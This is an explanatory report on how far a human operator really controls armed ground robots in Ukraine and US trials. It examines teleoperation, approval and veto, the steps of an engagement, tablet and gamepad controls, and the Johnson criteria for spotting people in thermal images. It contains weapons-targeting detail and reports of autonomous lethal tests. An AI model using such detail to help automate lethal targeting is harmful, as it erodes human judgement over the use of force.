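# Human control of armed ground robots: what supervision through a tablet does and does not guarantee

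## Armed ground robots and the claim that a human decides

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) moves on wheels, tracks or legs with no one aboard. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, compares most of the UGVs in the war between Russia and Ukraine to flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. They carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back. An armed ground robot is a UGV that carries a weapon, which may be a machine gun, grenade launcher, rocket or load of explosives. Reuters reporters watched soldiers of NC13, a Ukrainian unit that specialises in fighting with UGVs, prepare four-wheeled "Hyenas" that carry explosives up to enemy dugouts (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, The Jerusalem Post).

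A remote weapon station is a motorised gun mount with cameras, which a person aims and fires from a distance. Fitting one to an unarmed ground robot turns the robot into a weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry has approved a station with a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher, the Shablya MK19(M), according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). Mobility Engineering Technology's *US Army Tests Ground Robotics in Multinational Exercise* describes a US Army exercise in which troops playing the enemy used robots with a weapon station for the Javelin anti-tank missile. The gunner sees only what the station's cameras cover and learns of anything outside their field of view only if somebody else reports it, for instance the pilot of a drone overhead.

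Armies want these machines mainly to keep their own soldiers alive. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), small drones that a pilot steers by onboard camera now threaten almost anything that moves near the Ukrainian front, and ordinary vehicles can hardly cross the last stretch to deliver supplies or collect the wounded. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Reuters that infantry now perform a tenth of the tasks they did before that threat appeared. His corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. US European Command also wanted to know whether driverless vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate the enemy, according to Campbell and Slayton's *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (2026). But obstacles stop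 the robots, and they cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

### Teleoperation, approval and veto

In teleoperation, a person commands each movement and each shot. Reuters reporters saw this in NC13's command centre in the Kharkiv region, where operators with handheld controllers watched a black-and-white video feed and sprayed a tree line with machine-gun fire from a UGV.

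Under approval, which many writers call "human in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until a person commands it, but software may carry out many of the steps before that. According to The Decoder's *Rifle-carrying robot dogs first shown in 2021*, US Marine special forces have tested robot dogs with a weapon system that supposedly identifies targets by itself but needs an operator's permission to fire.

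Under veto control, or "human on the loop", the weapon will fire unless a person stops it. Suppose a robot guards a bridge at night. Its software marks a figure on the approach, the tablet shows a ten-second countdown with a cancel button, and the gun fires when the countdown reaches zero.

The bridge example is invented, but it shows that approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, asleep or cut off by jamming, the robot cannot fire under approval but can under veto. Teleoperation and approval are harder to tell apart from the outside, because in both a person presses a button and a gun fires. But a teleoperator has to search the picture for a target, while an operator who approves may be looking at one that software has already picked out. One machine can also combine arrangements, with software driving and a person controlling the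 gun.

### The scale of use in 2026

Most of the public figures come from Ukraine. Its defence ministry counted 7,511 UGV missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to the monthly series that the Ukrainian news site Слово и дело published in *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The total for the ten months is 171,253.

Purchase figures need more care, because a target has also been reported as a count. In April Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that Ukraine would contract 25,000 UGVs in the first half of the year, more than double the total for 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) gives 25,000 as the number ordered in that half-year, and adds a plan to produce 50,000 by the end of December. By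 July the ministry counted only a little over 22,000 under contract since January, according to Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). That figure covers contracts rather than deliveries. The ministry said thousands had been delivered by then, 2,069 of them through an online marketplace where units choose their own equipment.

These vehicles have no common design. BGR counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian manufacturers, and quotes an officer, Ivan Halenko, who complained that the motors, power connectors and even the nuts and bolts differ from one to the next. The controls very likely differ too, so a general assurance that Ukraine's robots keep a human in charge could be true of only some models. State purchasing may reduce this variety. In August 2026 the Defence Procurement Agency opened its first tenders for logistics and strike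 robots built to ministry specifications, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*. Such specifications are an obvious place to state what the operator must be able to see and stop.

Most of this activity does not involve shooting. The ministry describes the 31,398 missions in October as supply and evacuation runs, so the figure does not measure armed use. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that roughly 19 of every 20 tasks are logistics or evacuation in the units that rely most on robots. If that ratio held across the whole army, there would have been about 1,650 other missions in October, including jobs such as mine clearance as well as combat. This is a guess based on a secondary source's ratio, good to an order of magnitude at best. Logistics vehicles also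 make up the vast majority of the contracts, followed by engineering vehicles and then combat platforms.

Armed missions do happen, though, and some have been deadly. Noone recounts that north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, operators of three aerial drones and two UGVs with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad. In July 2026 Ukrainian forces put an ARK-1 robot with a machine gun ashore on the Kinburn Spit, but the result is unclear. BGR credits the Droid TW 12.7, a machine-gun robot that soldiers run from a tablet, with holding off Russian troops for 45 days. In November the Defense Express article *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed a Russian account of 28 armed robots in a single Ukrainian assault. That number remains unverified.

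### The claim in its makers' words

Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the clearest recent statement of the claim that a human decides after a trial of four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox in October 2026. Movement and detection were autonomous, he said, "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger" (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*). He also said the operator had full control over what to do with whatever the robots detected, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish account of the US Army's article. The operator receives each detection as an image cropped from the robot's view.

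Gregory's claim is about approval, and it is fairly exact. He promises that a human will give a command before the shot, but doesn't claim that a human searched the hillside.

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, made a stronger claim five years earlier. In October 2021 it showed a four-legged robot at an army trade fair in Washington with a 6.5 mm sniper rifle in a pod on its back. The pod had day and night cameras and an effective range of 1,200 metres. Jiren Parikh, the chief executive, denied that it was an autonomous weapon. "There is a human controlling the weapon, there is no autonomy or AI," he said in *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021). A few days later, in an update to Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* (2021), the company said that people had to operate both the weapon and the robot manually, and that the robot's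 limited autonomy covered only avoiding obstacles and following waypoints.

Parikh was describing a gun that a person operates remotely. TWZ, a defence news site, noted at the time that later versions might use AI to detect and lock on to possible threats, even with a person still involved in the firing, though neither Ghost nor the rifle's maker had said they were working on this. The Marines later tested Ghost's robots with a weapon system from another company, Onyx Industries, which, according to The Decoder, was supposed to identify the threats. A spokesman could truthfully have said in both 2021 and the later tests that a human decides, even though much of the operator's work had moved to the software in the meantime.

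A manufacturer's assurance also covers only the product as the manufacturer describes it. *In the GRASP of Death* (2026), an article in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street*, reports that Ghost's robots are now in use in the Gaza Strip and that an Israeli television segment from 2023 showed them firing assault rifles. The footage shows little about who aimed the rifles or on what information, and Parikh's statement at a trade fair two years earlier can't resolve either question.

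Ukrainian accounts emphasize tactics and automation. NC13's deputy commander, call sign "Bar", described to Reuters a tactic in which a UGV's machine gun pins down attacking troops while explosive drones strike them from above. In a press release that Noone quotes, the Ukrainian military said the main aim of a recent robot design competition was to "maximise the automation of the front lines" and reduce the risk to its personnel. That aim doesn't rule out a human decision on each shot, and NC13's operators do fire their own guns. But an army that wants as much automation as possible will feel some pressure to automate that decision too.

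### Cause, judgement and answerability

Kelsey D. Atherton, who wrote the Popular Science report, later argued in the newsletter athertonkd that legged, tracked and flying robots all raise the same questions: which parts are autonomous, which parts people control or direct, and when people will use the weapon to kill. "A human is in the loop" is too short an answer because it combines three claims. The first is that a person's command set off the shot. The second is that, before giving the command, that person worked out what the target was and concluded that it was lawful to attack. The third is that an identifiable person will have to answer for the shot if it was wrong.

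An operation in the summer of 2025 shows why they need separating. NC13 took a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and UGVs. According to the brigade's commanders, in an account Military Times cites from CNN, the Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them into captivity. For that to happen, somebody on the Ukrainian side had to see the sign and understand it.

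In another version of this case, the same soldiers stand by the same dugout, but the operator is working by approval, and the software sends a picture cropped tightly around one man with a rifle on his shoulder. The sign is outside the crop, in the hands of the man next to him. The operator presses "approve" and the gun fires.

The claim about cause is entirely true here, since the robot would not have fired if the operator had not pressed the button. The claim about judgement is false in the sense that matters, because the operator judged a picture that left out the one fact that made the attack unlawful. As for answerability, the operator can point to the picture, the software's developer to the operator's approval, and the commander to the procedure they both followed. The button press identifies only who was holding the tablet, unless the army settled in advance who answers for such a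 shot.

Cause is also by far the easiest of the three to demonstrate. An engineer can build a weapon that fires only when someone presses a button, and visitors to a firing range can watch it work. Judgement depends on what the operator saw and had time to think about, which visitors cannot see. Records help only if they cover those things. Ukraine's military logs and verifies its supply and evacuation missions in a battlefield system called DELTA, which is good evidence that a mission took place. To check an operator's judgement, an investigator would need the image on the screen at the moment of the command and the time the operator spent looking at it.

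Teleoperation alone does not guarantee that operators know whom they are firing at. A person who aims by hand at a tree line on a black-and-white feed has caused the burst of fire but may not know who is among the trees. NC13's operators may well have known, from a drone overhead or from troops nearby, but their manual control of the weapon does not establish whether they did.

Supporters of armed robots can fairly reply that a frightened soldier in a trench often fires on worse information than a camera provides, and has to fire quickly or die. The robot's operator sits under cover and risks only a machine, so the operator can wait, look again and hold fire. Parikh noted in 2021 that the operator stays hidden and out of the line of fire. The reply is right about the operator's own safety, but it is weaker where the robot is protecting other people. When a UGV's machine gun is holding back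 an assault on a position with soldiers in it, a second look delays the fire protecting those soldiers, and the operator knows it. Whether distance improves judgement then depends on the camera picture, the operator's workload and the orders, which a claim about who presses the trigger does not cover.

### Meaningful human control

The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Such control requires that the person in charge has the information, time and power to decide on each use of force, and that others can hold that person to account for it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where the person merely presses a button. Of the three claims contained in "a human is in the loop", meaningful human control treats the one about cause as a minimum and also requires the other two.

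Information means that the operator sees enough, and knows enough about the surroundings, to tell a lawful target from a person the law protects. The operator in the hypothetical surrender lacked this information.

The operator needs enough time before the shot to look for more evidence when the first image leaves doubt. In Stanford CIS's *A Dogfight Renews Concerns About AI's Lethal Potential*, Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, wonders whether a fast, overwhelming swarm of robots is really compatible with a human in the loop. He sees a tension between meaningful human control and some of the advantages that AI gives in war. Speed is one of the things armies are paying for, and each pause for a human check reduces it.

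An operator's power to refuse a shot depends partly on technology. The refusal has to reach the robot and take effect, so under veto the "stop" command must arrive before the gun fires. The power to refuse also depends on orders and incentives. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian units earn points for each successful ground-robot mission and spend them on new equipment. If strike missions earn points in the same way as supply runs, an operator who declines a doubtful shot may deprive the unit of equipment it needs.

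## Which steps the operator does and which the machine does

How much an operator can refuse depends on which steps of an engagement the operator does. An engagement by an armed ground robot has about ten steps: moving into position, searching, detecting, classifying, choosing a target, aiming, correcting for range and wind, firing, assessing the result and ceasing fire. These steps overlap, and in a hurried engagement several happen within a second or two. Each step still relies on the result of the one before it, so an early mistake affects the shot unless somebody catches it.

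DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7, the robot from the 45-day defence, is a useful example because many descriptions of it are public. The Ukrainian company's robot runs on tracks and carries a Browning M2, a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun. At its launch DevDroid quoted a price of $26,000 to $29,000 and a load of 300 rounds, according to dev.ua's *The Droid TW 12.7 robotic complex was the first in Ukraine*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* lists 480 to 1,000 rounds, depending on the version. Almost everything public about the robot comes from DevDroid, the ministry or the units that use it, and these accounts also differ on more important points than ammunition.

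### From the drive forward to the choice of a target

Moving into position means following a route to a destination and ending with the gun facing a particular stretch of ground. People directed this step during the 45-day defence. United24 Media reports that the operator started the robot each morning from a safer place and sent it forward. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), citing an interview in Business Insider, reports that the robot changed position when the command and observation post asked. Spetstechnoexport's *Droid TW-12.7*, a data sheet from a Ukrainian state arms exporter, lists a top speed of 7 km/h, at which a five-kilometre drive takes more than 40 minutes.

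DevDroid says the robot has elements of AI for autonomous movement, so software could do some of the driving. But in dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, NC13's commander, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, calls his soldiers "partly autonomy haters". He accepts software that helps aim a gun and watch a sector, but rejects software that drives a combat robot from one point to another or makes its own decisions. He sees the robot as a replacement for a soldier's hands. A manufacturer's list of features therefore does not reliably show which ones a given unit uses.

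Searching means scanning the ground for anything that deserves a closer look. The Droid has a long-range daytime camera, a wide-angle daytime camera and a thermal camera, which shows warm bodies against a cooler background. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, said in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* that the wide-angle camera shows the operator what is in front of the robot and which areas look clear.

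In the 45-day defence, the robot's own cameras provided only part of the surveillance. Drones overhead watched continuously and reported enemy movement, a Third Army Corps spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The operator opened fire when signalled to do so, after a threat had been confirmed. The spokesperson did not say who confirmed it. If someone at the command post did, the operator fired on another person's judgement, as artillery crews routinely do, and the operator's screen would have shown only part of what led to the shot.

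The Droid has two detection modes. One alerts the operator when any object moves, and the other responds to people. Operators can switch between them, according to NextGen Defense. A simple movement detector compares each frame with the one before and flags whatever changed. It should react to a crawling soldier, a dog and a branch in the wind alike, and miss a man lying still. A people detector looks for shapes it has learned, in the Droid's case from a large volume of combat footage. It can find a man lying still but may miss him if a bush breaks up his outline. Such detectors generally behave this way, but Poritskyi described only what the Droid's modes respond to, not how they work.

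Poritskyi claims that the daytime camera can detect soldiers at up to 1,000 metres and the thermal camera at up to 600 or 700. Two reports of the interview disagree about whether the thermal range depends on the weather. Militarnyi reports that it does, while dev.ua's *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets* reports that it does not. Militarnyi's version is much more plausible, since fog and rain weaken a thermal image. The ministry's figures are higher, at 1.5 km by day and 1 km by night, and may refer to other cameras or to larger targets. None of these claims includes a false alarm rate or the share of people the software misses at the given distance, so they are weak evidence of reliability. The gun's stated range is 1 km, so if Poritskyi's thermal figure is right, an operator at night can shoot at least 300 metres farther than the software can detect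 a person.

Classification should establish that a detected object is an enemy soldier who is still fighting. The people mode establishes only that it is a person, but descriptions of the mode tend to claim more. Poritskyi spoke of detecting people, while BGR writes of a mode for identifying enemy soldiers and NextGen Defense of software that distinguishes hostile soldiers from other objects. There was similar coverage of an earlier DevDroid turret. Video from a 2023 trial with Ukraine's National Guard showed people in red and blue boxes, and EurAsian Times took the colours to mean hostile and friendly, though it acknowledged that the principle behind them was unclear.

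Vadym, a DevDroid representative who gave only his first name, warned in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because both may be wearing the same uniform. His account deserves more weight than the more flattering ones because he had a commercial reason to claim the opposite. The operator of this robot therefore has to work out who the person is from whatever detail the picture shows and from what other people report.

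The choice of a target depends on the operator's orders, the position of friendly troops and the figures in view. An operator who aims by hand chooses by pointing the gun. If the software marks targets, the operator can tap a box instead, but the software has already influenced the choice by marking some figures and not others. It is unclear whether the Droid's software also picks one figure over another. The ministry writes of "autonomous target acquisition", and in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Ministry unveils AI-powered Droid TW combat robot* (2025) it says that additional equipment can detect, recognise and track targets autonomously. Spetstechnoexport offers manual or "AI-assisted automatic targeting". Any of these phrases could include making that choice, but need not.

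### From aiming to ceasing fire

Once there is a target, tracking software can hold the gun on it by measuring how far the target is from the centre of the sight and driving the mount's motors to close the gap, many times a second. The mount on DevDroid's NW 40, a related robot with a grenade launcher, turns at more than 100 degrees a second, according to United24 Media. Following a person on foot requires far less speed, since someone 500 metres away who walks across the view at 1.5 metres a second moves through only 0.17 degrees a second. The extra speed is useful for switching targets, because a quarter turn takes about a second. If the operator's view turns with the gun, the operator has very little time to see who is standing near the new target.

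The ballistic computer calculates where the barrel must point for the bullet to hit the target. It needs at least the distance to the target and the type of ammunition, and if the target is moving, the target's speed and direction. A 12.7 mm bullet leaves the Browning at about 890 metres a second, so it takes at least 1.1 seconds to travel a kilometre. In that time gravity pulls the bullet down about 6 metres (½*gt*², where *t* is the flight time), and a man walking across the line of fire covers 1.7 metres. Air resistance slows the bullet, which increases both distances.

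Few people can make that correction by eye on the first shot, so leaving it to a computer gives up very little human control. But the operator can't easily see when the computer has the distance wrong, and the burst may then pass above or below a correctly chosen target and hit somebody else. Neither the ministry nor Spetstechnoexport mentions a wind sensor. Without one, the operator has to watch where the first rounds land and shift the aim.

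A person fires the Droid's gun. Vadym told the BBC that DevDroid's guns have no automatic shooting option because of concern about friendly fire. According to dev.ua, the company's co-founder Oleg Prots also wants an operator to fire the final shot, after receiving all the information about the target from the AI. That condition weakens his safeguard, because an operator who knows only what the software supplies cannot check it against anything else. This is why the drones overhead matter so much in how NC13 works.

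After the burst, somebody has to judge whether the target is dead, wounded, hiding or trying to surrender. The law protects a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight, but software that detects people may well keep marking him with a box, because he is still a person. DevDroid and the ministry do not include this assessment among the features they advertise, so the operator and whoever is watching the drone feeds presumably make it. Some developers want to automate it on aerial drones. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, described to the BBC a future drone that, after a soldier pressed one button, would find its target, drop explosives, assess the damage and fly home.

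Whether the operator or the machine ends a burst depends on how the fire button works. EurAsian Times asked of the 2023 turret whether the operator has to end the firing command or the gun stops by itself. If the gun fires only while the operator holds a trigger, letting go ends the burst. If one tap starts a burst of fixed length, the software ends it. A Browning M2 fires roughly eight to ten rounds a second, and a man who throws down his rifle after the first round of a fixed burst is still in the path of the rest unless the operator has a separate stop command.

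### What the operator holds

Reports differ on the control device. *The Ministry of Defence has codified the Droid TW 12.7*, the Ukrainian ministry's notice of the robot's adoption, mentions only a tablet. The ministry's longer description and Army Recognition's *Ukraine develops Droid TW 12.7 unmanned ground vehicle* both list a tablet or a gamepad. NC13 uses PlayStation 5 controllers and similar devices, according to the Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset. Simple controllers proved the most reliable, and a purpose-built one would have cost too much and taken too long to produce.

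These accounts are compatible, because a screen has to show the video and menus, and a game controller can supply the sticks and triggers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones* (2025) reports that DevDroid's control system, Droid Box, works with a tablet screen or a gamepad. The system can also run the company's Wolly weapon module, which DevDroid has demonstrated under the control of an Apple headset.

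A touch screen is good for choosing among a few clear options. The operator can tap a marked figure, set waypoints on a map, switch from the movement mode to the people mode or enlarge part of the picture. It is bad for fine aiming. If the video is 20 cm wide on the tablet and covers 10 degrees, the scene at one kilometre is about 175 metres across. A fingertip one centimetre wide then hides nearly nine metres of it, and a standing man is little more than half a millimetre wide on the screen. Zooming in to two degrees makes him almost three millimetres wide, still far narrower than the fingertip.

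A touch screen also has no button that the operator can find by feel. A gunner can rest a finger on a trigger and keep watching the target, while a tablet user may have to look away to find the fire button, perhaps in gloves or with rain on the screen. Makers of unarmed robots divide the controls in a similar way. In AeroVironment's *Robo Command Datasheet*, the control station for two families of ground robots has a touch screen for video and pre-programmed sequences, and hand controllers for precise arm movements.

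The input device influences whether the crew or the software aims. With a tablet alone, tapping a box and letting the software track the target is much easier than dragging a crosshair, so the crew has a practical reason to leave the aiming to the machine. A gamepad makes aiming by hand feasible, though the crew can still use tracking.

An NC13 officer told United24 that anyone who has played video games can drive the robot right away, and that shooting isn't hard either. He said the hard part is planning and preparing the mission. Officials in a Washington Technology article said that not every drone pilot can sit down and run a ground robot, because the ground has far more obstacles than the air and the operator has to understand the terrain.

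Published ranges conflict more seriously:

- DevDroid gave a range of 15 km at the launch.
- BGR gives an operating range of 13.6 miles, about 22 km.
- Charter 97 attributes an operating radius of 24 km to the developer.
- Spetstechnoexport separates an operational range of 25 km from a radius of 5 km around the control station.

The exporter's distinction probably explains part of the spread. The larger figure would be how far the robot can travel, and the smaller one how far it can go from its operator with the basic radio. Optional mesh, mobile-phone and Starlink connections extend the control range. The accounts of the 45-day defence also disagree. Washington Technology puts the operator about 10 km away, while Charter 97 says the crew that serviced the robot was about 4 km from the front. Verkkouutiset reports that the robot returned to its operators for ammunition and charging. Perhaps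 the crew moved during those weeks, or one of the figures is wrong.

### The Buria turret and its two operators

Operators work from much farther away with the Buria, a remote weapon station from the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics that carries a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. Soldiers first used it in fixed, hidden positions. Mykyta Rozhkov, the company's chief business development officer, told Business Insider that the company now also mounts it on ground robots, which two operators drive along the forest lines from 20, 40 or 50 km away to stop small groups of Russian infiltrators. News Anyway relayed the interview.

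News Anyway writes that the robots drive autonomously towards Russian positions, but in the quotation that follows, Rozhkov says that the two operators are driving. The article also says that the turret can operate autonomously for up to 48 hours. For a gun mount, that very likely means time without a recharge or a visit from the crew, and it is not evidence that the turret fires by itself.

Two operators could divide the work, with one driving while the other watches and shoots, though Rozhkov does not say that they do. On the Zmiy Droid 12.7, which combines DevDroid's gun module with another company's vehicle, one operator can run both the vehicle and the weapon from a single control module, according to The Odessa Journal. A second operator lets the gunner pay more attention to the target and may notice something the gunner has missed.

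The Buria also has a ballistic calculator and can store data on up to 256 targets. If a crew saves places in advance, such as a gap in a tree line, it makes part of the targeting decision before anybody is there. The operator can then aim the launcher at a saved place quickly, but still has to check who has entered it since. According to News Anyway, the turret has a reach of up to 2 km, and 1,100 metres for precise fire from a vehicle. A high-velocity 40 mm grenade leaves the barrel at about 240 metres a second and takes more than four and a half seconds to cover 1,100 metres, during which nobody can call it back.

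### Three configurations on the same screen

There are many ways to divide the ten steps between the operator and an armed ground robot. The table shows three, which correspond to teleoperation, approval and veto.

| Step | Hand-aimed remote fire | Machine tracking with approval | Machine fire with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move into position | Operator drives | Operator drives or sets waypoints | Operator drives, sets waypoints or assigns a sector |
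| Search | Operator scans the video | Software scans, and the operator may too | Software scans |
| Detect | Operator notices a figure | Software marks a figure | Software marks a figure |
| Classify | Operator judges who it is | Software labels a person, operator judges who it is | Software's label stands unless the operator objects |
| Choose a target | Operator points the gun | Operator taps a box or accepts the software's pick | Software applies preset rules |
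| Aim | Operator moves the sight | Software tracks | Software tracks |
| Correct for range and wind | Operator, with or without a ballistic computer | Ballistic computer | Ballistic computer |
| Fire | Operator pulls a trigger or presses a button | Gun fires only after the operator approves | Gun fires unless the operator cancels |
| Assess | Operator | Operator, with tracking as an aid | Software, and the operator if watching |
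| Cease fire | Operator lets go | Operator stops the gun or the set burst ends | Software ends the burst, or the operator stops it |

Hand-aimed remote fire is the oldest of the three in Ukraine. DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor* describes how soldiers in Avdiivka used an armed robot against fighters in a house well before the full-scale invasion of 2022. They operated it with hand controls and a computer that showed several camera views.

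A DevDroid trench turret from 2023 rises and signals the operator when its software detects movement or people. The software aims and calculates the ballistics, and the operator only has to approve the shot, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian company devDroid develops AI-controlled turret for trench defense*, which relies on a social media post. Some anti-drone guns divide the work in the same way. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* describes a turret, used by more than ten Ukrainian units, on which the operator confirms the strike with one button. The American Bullfrog turret also aims automatically, and a human presses the button, according to Fortune (2025). When the target is a drone, the operator doesn't have to judge surrender or civilian status, so approving a shot takes much less judgment than it would against a person.

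Machine fire with veto remains hypothetical for the Droid. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. It also reports a manufacturer's confirmation that drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test with no human in the loop. If nobody could stop the drones after launch, the table does not cover that test.

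All three arrangements can run on one tablet with nearly the same display. For example, the screen might show live video with a yellow box around a figure and a large red button in the corner. With hand aiming, the box is a hint, and the button fires the gun wherever the operator has pointed it. Under approval, the button releases fire at the figure the software is tracking. Under veto, the button cancels the shot. Footage of the screen would look nearly the same in each case unless the designer had added a label or a countdown. To tell the arrangements apart, an observer has to learn whether the operator or the software moved the sight, and what the gun does when nobody touches the screen.

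The Droid already fits the first two columns if, as Spetstechnoexport says, it offers both manual and AI-assisted targeting. People at DevDroid think the third is also within reach. "We can enable it," Vadym told the BBC of automatic fire, but he said the company first needs more experience and feedback from the ground forces to know when it is safe. The only problem Prots sees with making the turrets fully autonomous is "a lot of legal conflicts". In 2023 Poritskyi described the company's mission as teaching turrets to kill Russian soldiers on Ukrainian soil "without human involvement".

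These remarks deserve some skepticism because they come from people who sell turrets. Connecting a detector to a trigger is easy, but making it fire only at the right people remains unsolved, as Vadym's own worry about uniforms implies. The analyst Kateryna Bondar, in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, considers full autonomy far from deployment at the front and finds only separate functions there, such as autonomous navigation and automatic target recognition. Her view is consistent with DevDroid's that a person still links these functions by giving the command to fire.

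A software update can change what the operator's controls do without any visible change to the robot or the tablet. DevDroid told Militarnyi that Droid Box runs on more than 1,000 robots of various types and fits eight different platforms (*Ukrainian Defense Ministry Clears Droid Box UGV Control System for Military Use*), so one update could alter the controls of very different vehicles. According to News Anyway, Frontline Robotics may adjust its products up to 20 times a month, in addition to two larger updates a year. An inspector who has established what the Buria's fire button does would therefore have to check again a month later.

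## What the operator can see and identify on the screen

An operator has grounds to refuse a shot only if they see a reason on the screen or somebody else reports one. Camera engineers distinguish three tasks in viewing an image. Detection means noticing that something is there. Recognition means telling what kind of thing it is, for instance a person rather than a deer. Identification means telling it apart from others of its kind, such as an enemy rifleman from a farm worker with a spade.

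*Target Recognition and Classification*, a page by the thermal camera maker FLIR, counts a target as detected once a hot spot appears on the monitor, even if it fills a single pixel. FLIR avoids the word "identification" for people because a thermal camera can't really determine who somebody is.

Whether a shot at a person is lawful depends on facts that detection alone does not provide, and international humanitarian law (IHL) requires attackers to check those facts as far as feasible. The operator needs to know whether the person is wearing a uniform, and whose, whether he has a weapon, and what he is doing. The law protects a soldier who is badly wounded or surrendering, even if he is in full uniform with a rifle beside him. The operator also needs to know whether other people are nearby, since a burst can hit them.

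A thermal picture makes several of these checks harder because it records heat, not colour. The operator can't see the colour of tape on a sleeve, and a bloodstain may not stand out. Writing on a cardboard sign would very likely be invisible, since the ink and the card are at almost the same temperature.

### The Johnson criteria and a worked example

The usual measure of how much detail each task needs dates from 1958, when John Johnson was working on night vision for the US Army. He compared how well observers did with military targets against the finest pattern of dark and light bars they could make out through the same device. A line pair is one dark bar and one light bar, and a digital camera needs at least two pixels to show it.

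*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives Johnson's results as the number of line pairs across the target at which a group of observers succeeds half the time. Detection takes 1 line pair, telling which way the target faces takes 1.4, recognition takes 4 and identification takes 6.4. The margins run from a quarter of a line pair for detection to one and a half for identification. Johnson's classes were things like jeeps and tanks, so recognising a target as a person does not establish which side that person is on.

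Suppose a robot's thermal camera produces an image 640 pixels wide with a 6-degree field of view, and a figure appears 700 metres away. Militarnyi reports that DevDroid gives 700 metres as the upper end of the range at which its thermal camera detects people. The image width and field of view are assumptions and do not describe DevDroid's camera.

- The picture covers 2 × 700 × tan 3°, or about 73 metres from side to side.
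- Dividing 640 pixels by 73 metres gives 8.7 pixels per metre.
- A person taken as 0.75 metres across therefore gets about 6.5 pixels, or 3.3 line pairs.

At 700 metres, the figure spans more than three times the line pairs needed for detection, but fewer than the 4 needed for recognition. The probability of success at each task can be estimated with a formula that Johnson and Lawson introduced in 1974 and later researchers refined. If *r* is the number of line pairs available divided by the number needed for a 50% chance, the probability is *r*^E / (1 + *r*^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7*r*. For this figure, the formula gives better than 99% for detection, about 34% for recognition and about 11% for identification, so an operator would almost certainly notice the figure but usually could not tell what it was.

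These percentages are less certain than they look. The 0.75 metres is a convention that allows for a person's height as well as width. Johnson generally used the smallest dimension, and with a man's width of half a metre, the chance of recognition drops to about 13%. A 1990 model called ACQUIRE requires only 3 line pairs for recognition, which raises the chance to about 57%. The criteria are useful for comparing cameras and spotting absurd claims, but not for certifying a particular shot.

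The models also leave out much of what matters on a battlefield. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which detection required 0.5 line pairs against a plain background and 2.5 against a cluttered one. If detection requires 2.5 line pairs, the chance of detecting the man at 700 metres falls to about 73%, so the operator might miss him among rubble about one time in four. Observers also differ. In a 1969 study of symbol recognition, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%, and Sjaardema and colleagues consider the neglect of such differences the models' main weakness.

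### Experiments with people as targets

The US Army experiment in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, 2010) tested a distinction much closer to the one an operator has to make. Seven actors dressed as three kinds of friendly troops, three kinds of enemy fighters and three kinds of non-combatants. Many of their props looked alike from a distance, such as the fighters' rocket launcher, a labourer's stack of pipes and a reporter's camera, all carried on the shoulder.

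The observers, mostly active-duty military personnel, first had to score at least 95% on practice videos. The researchers then blurred the test pictures in steps, which removes detail much as distance does, and asked the observers to choose among the nine kinds with no time limit. This gave a measure called V50, the amount of detail at which observers choose correctly half the time, after correcting for guessing. V50 values can be compared with each other, but they are on a different scale from Johnson's line pairs.

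With an uncooled thermal camera by day, V50 was 16 for videos of a walking figure and 63 for still pictures, so the stills required about four times as much detail. The detail a camera can resolve on a target is inversely proportional to distance, so if an operator could just manage the task with video of a walking man at 400 metres, the same camera would have to be about 100 metres away for the operator to manage it with a still. At night the gap was smaller, with a V50 of 24 for videos and 56 for stills. Movement may not explain all of the difference, because the videos showed the actors from every side, while each still showed only the front or the left.

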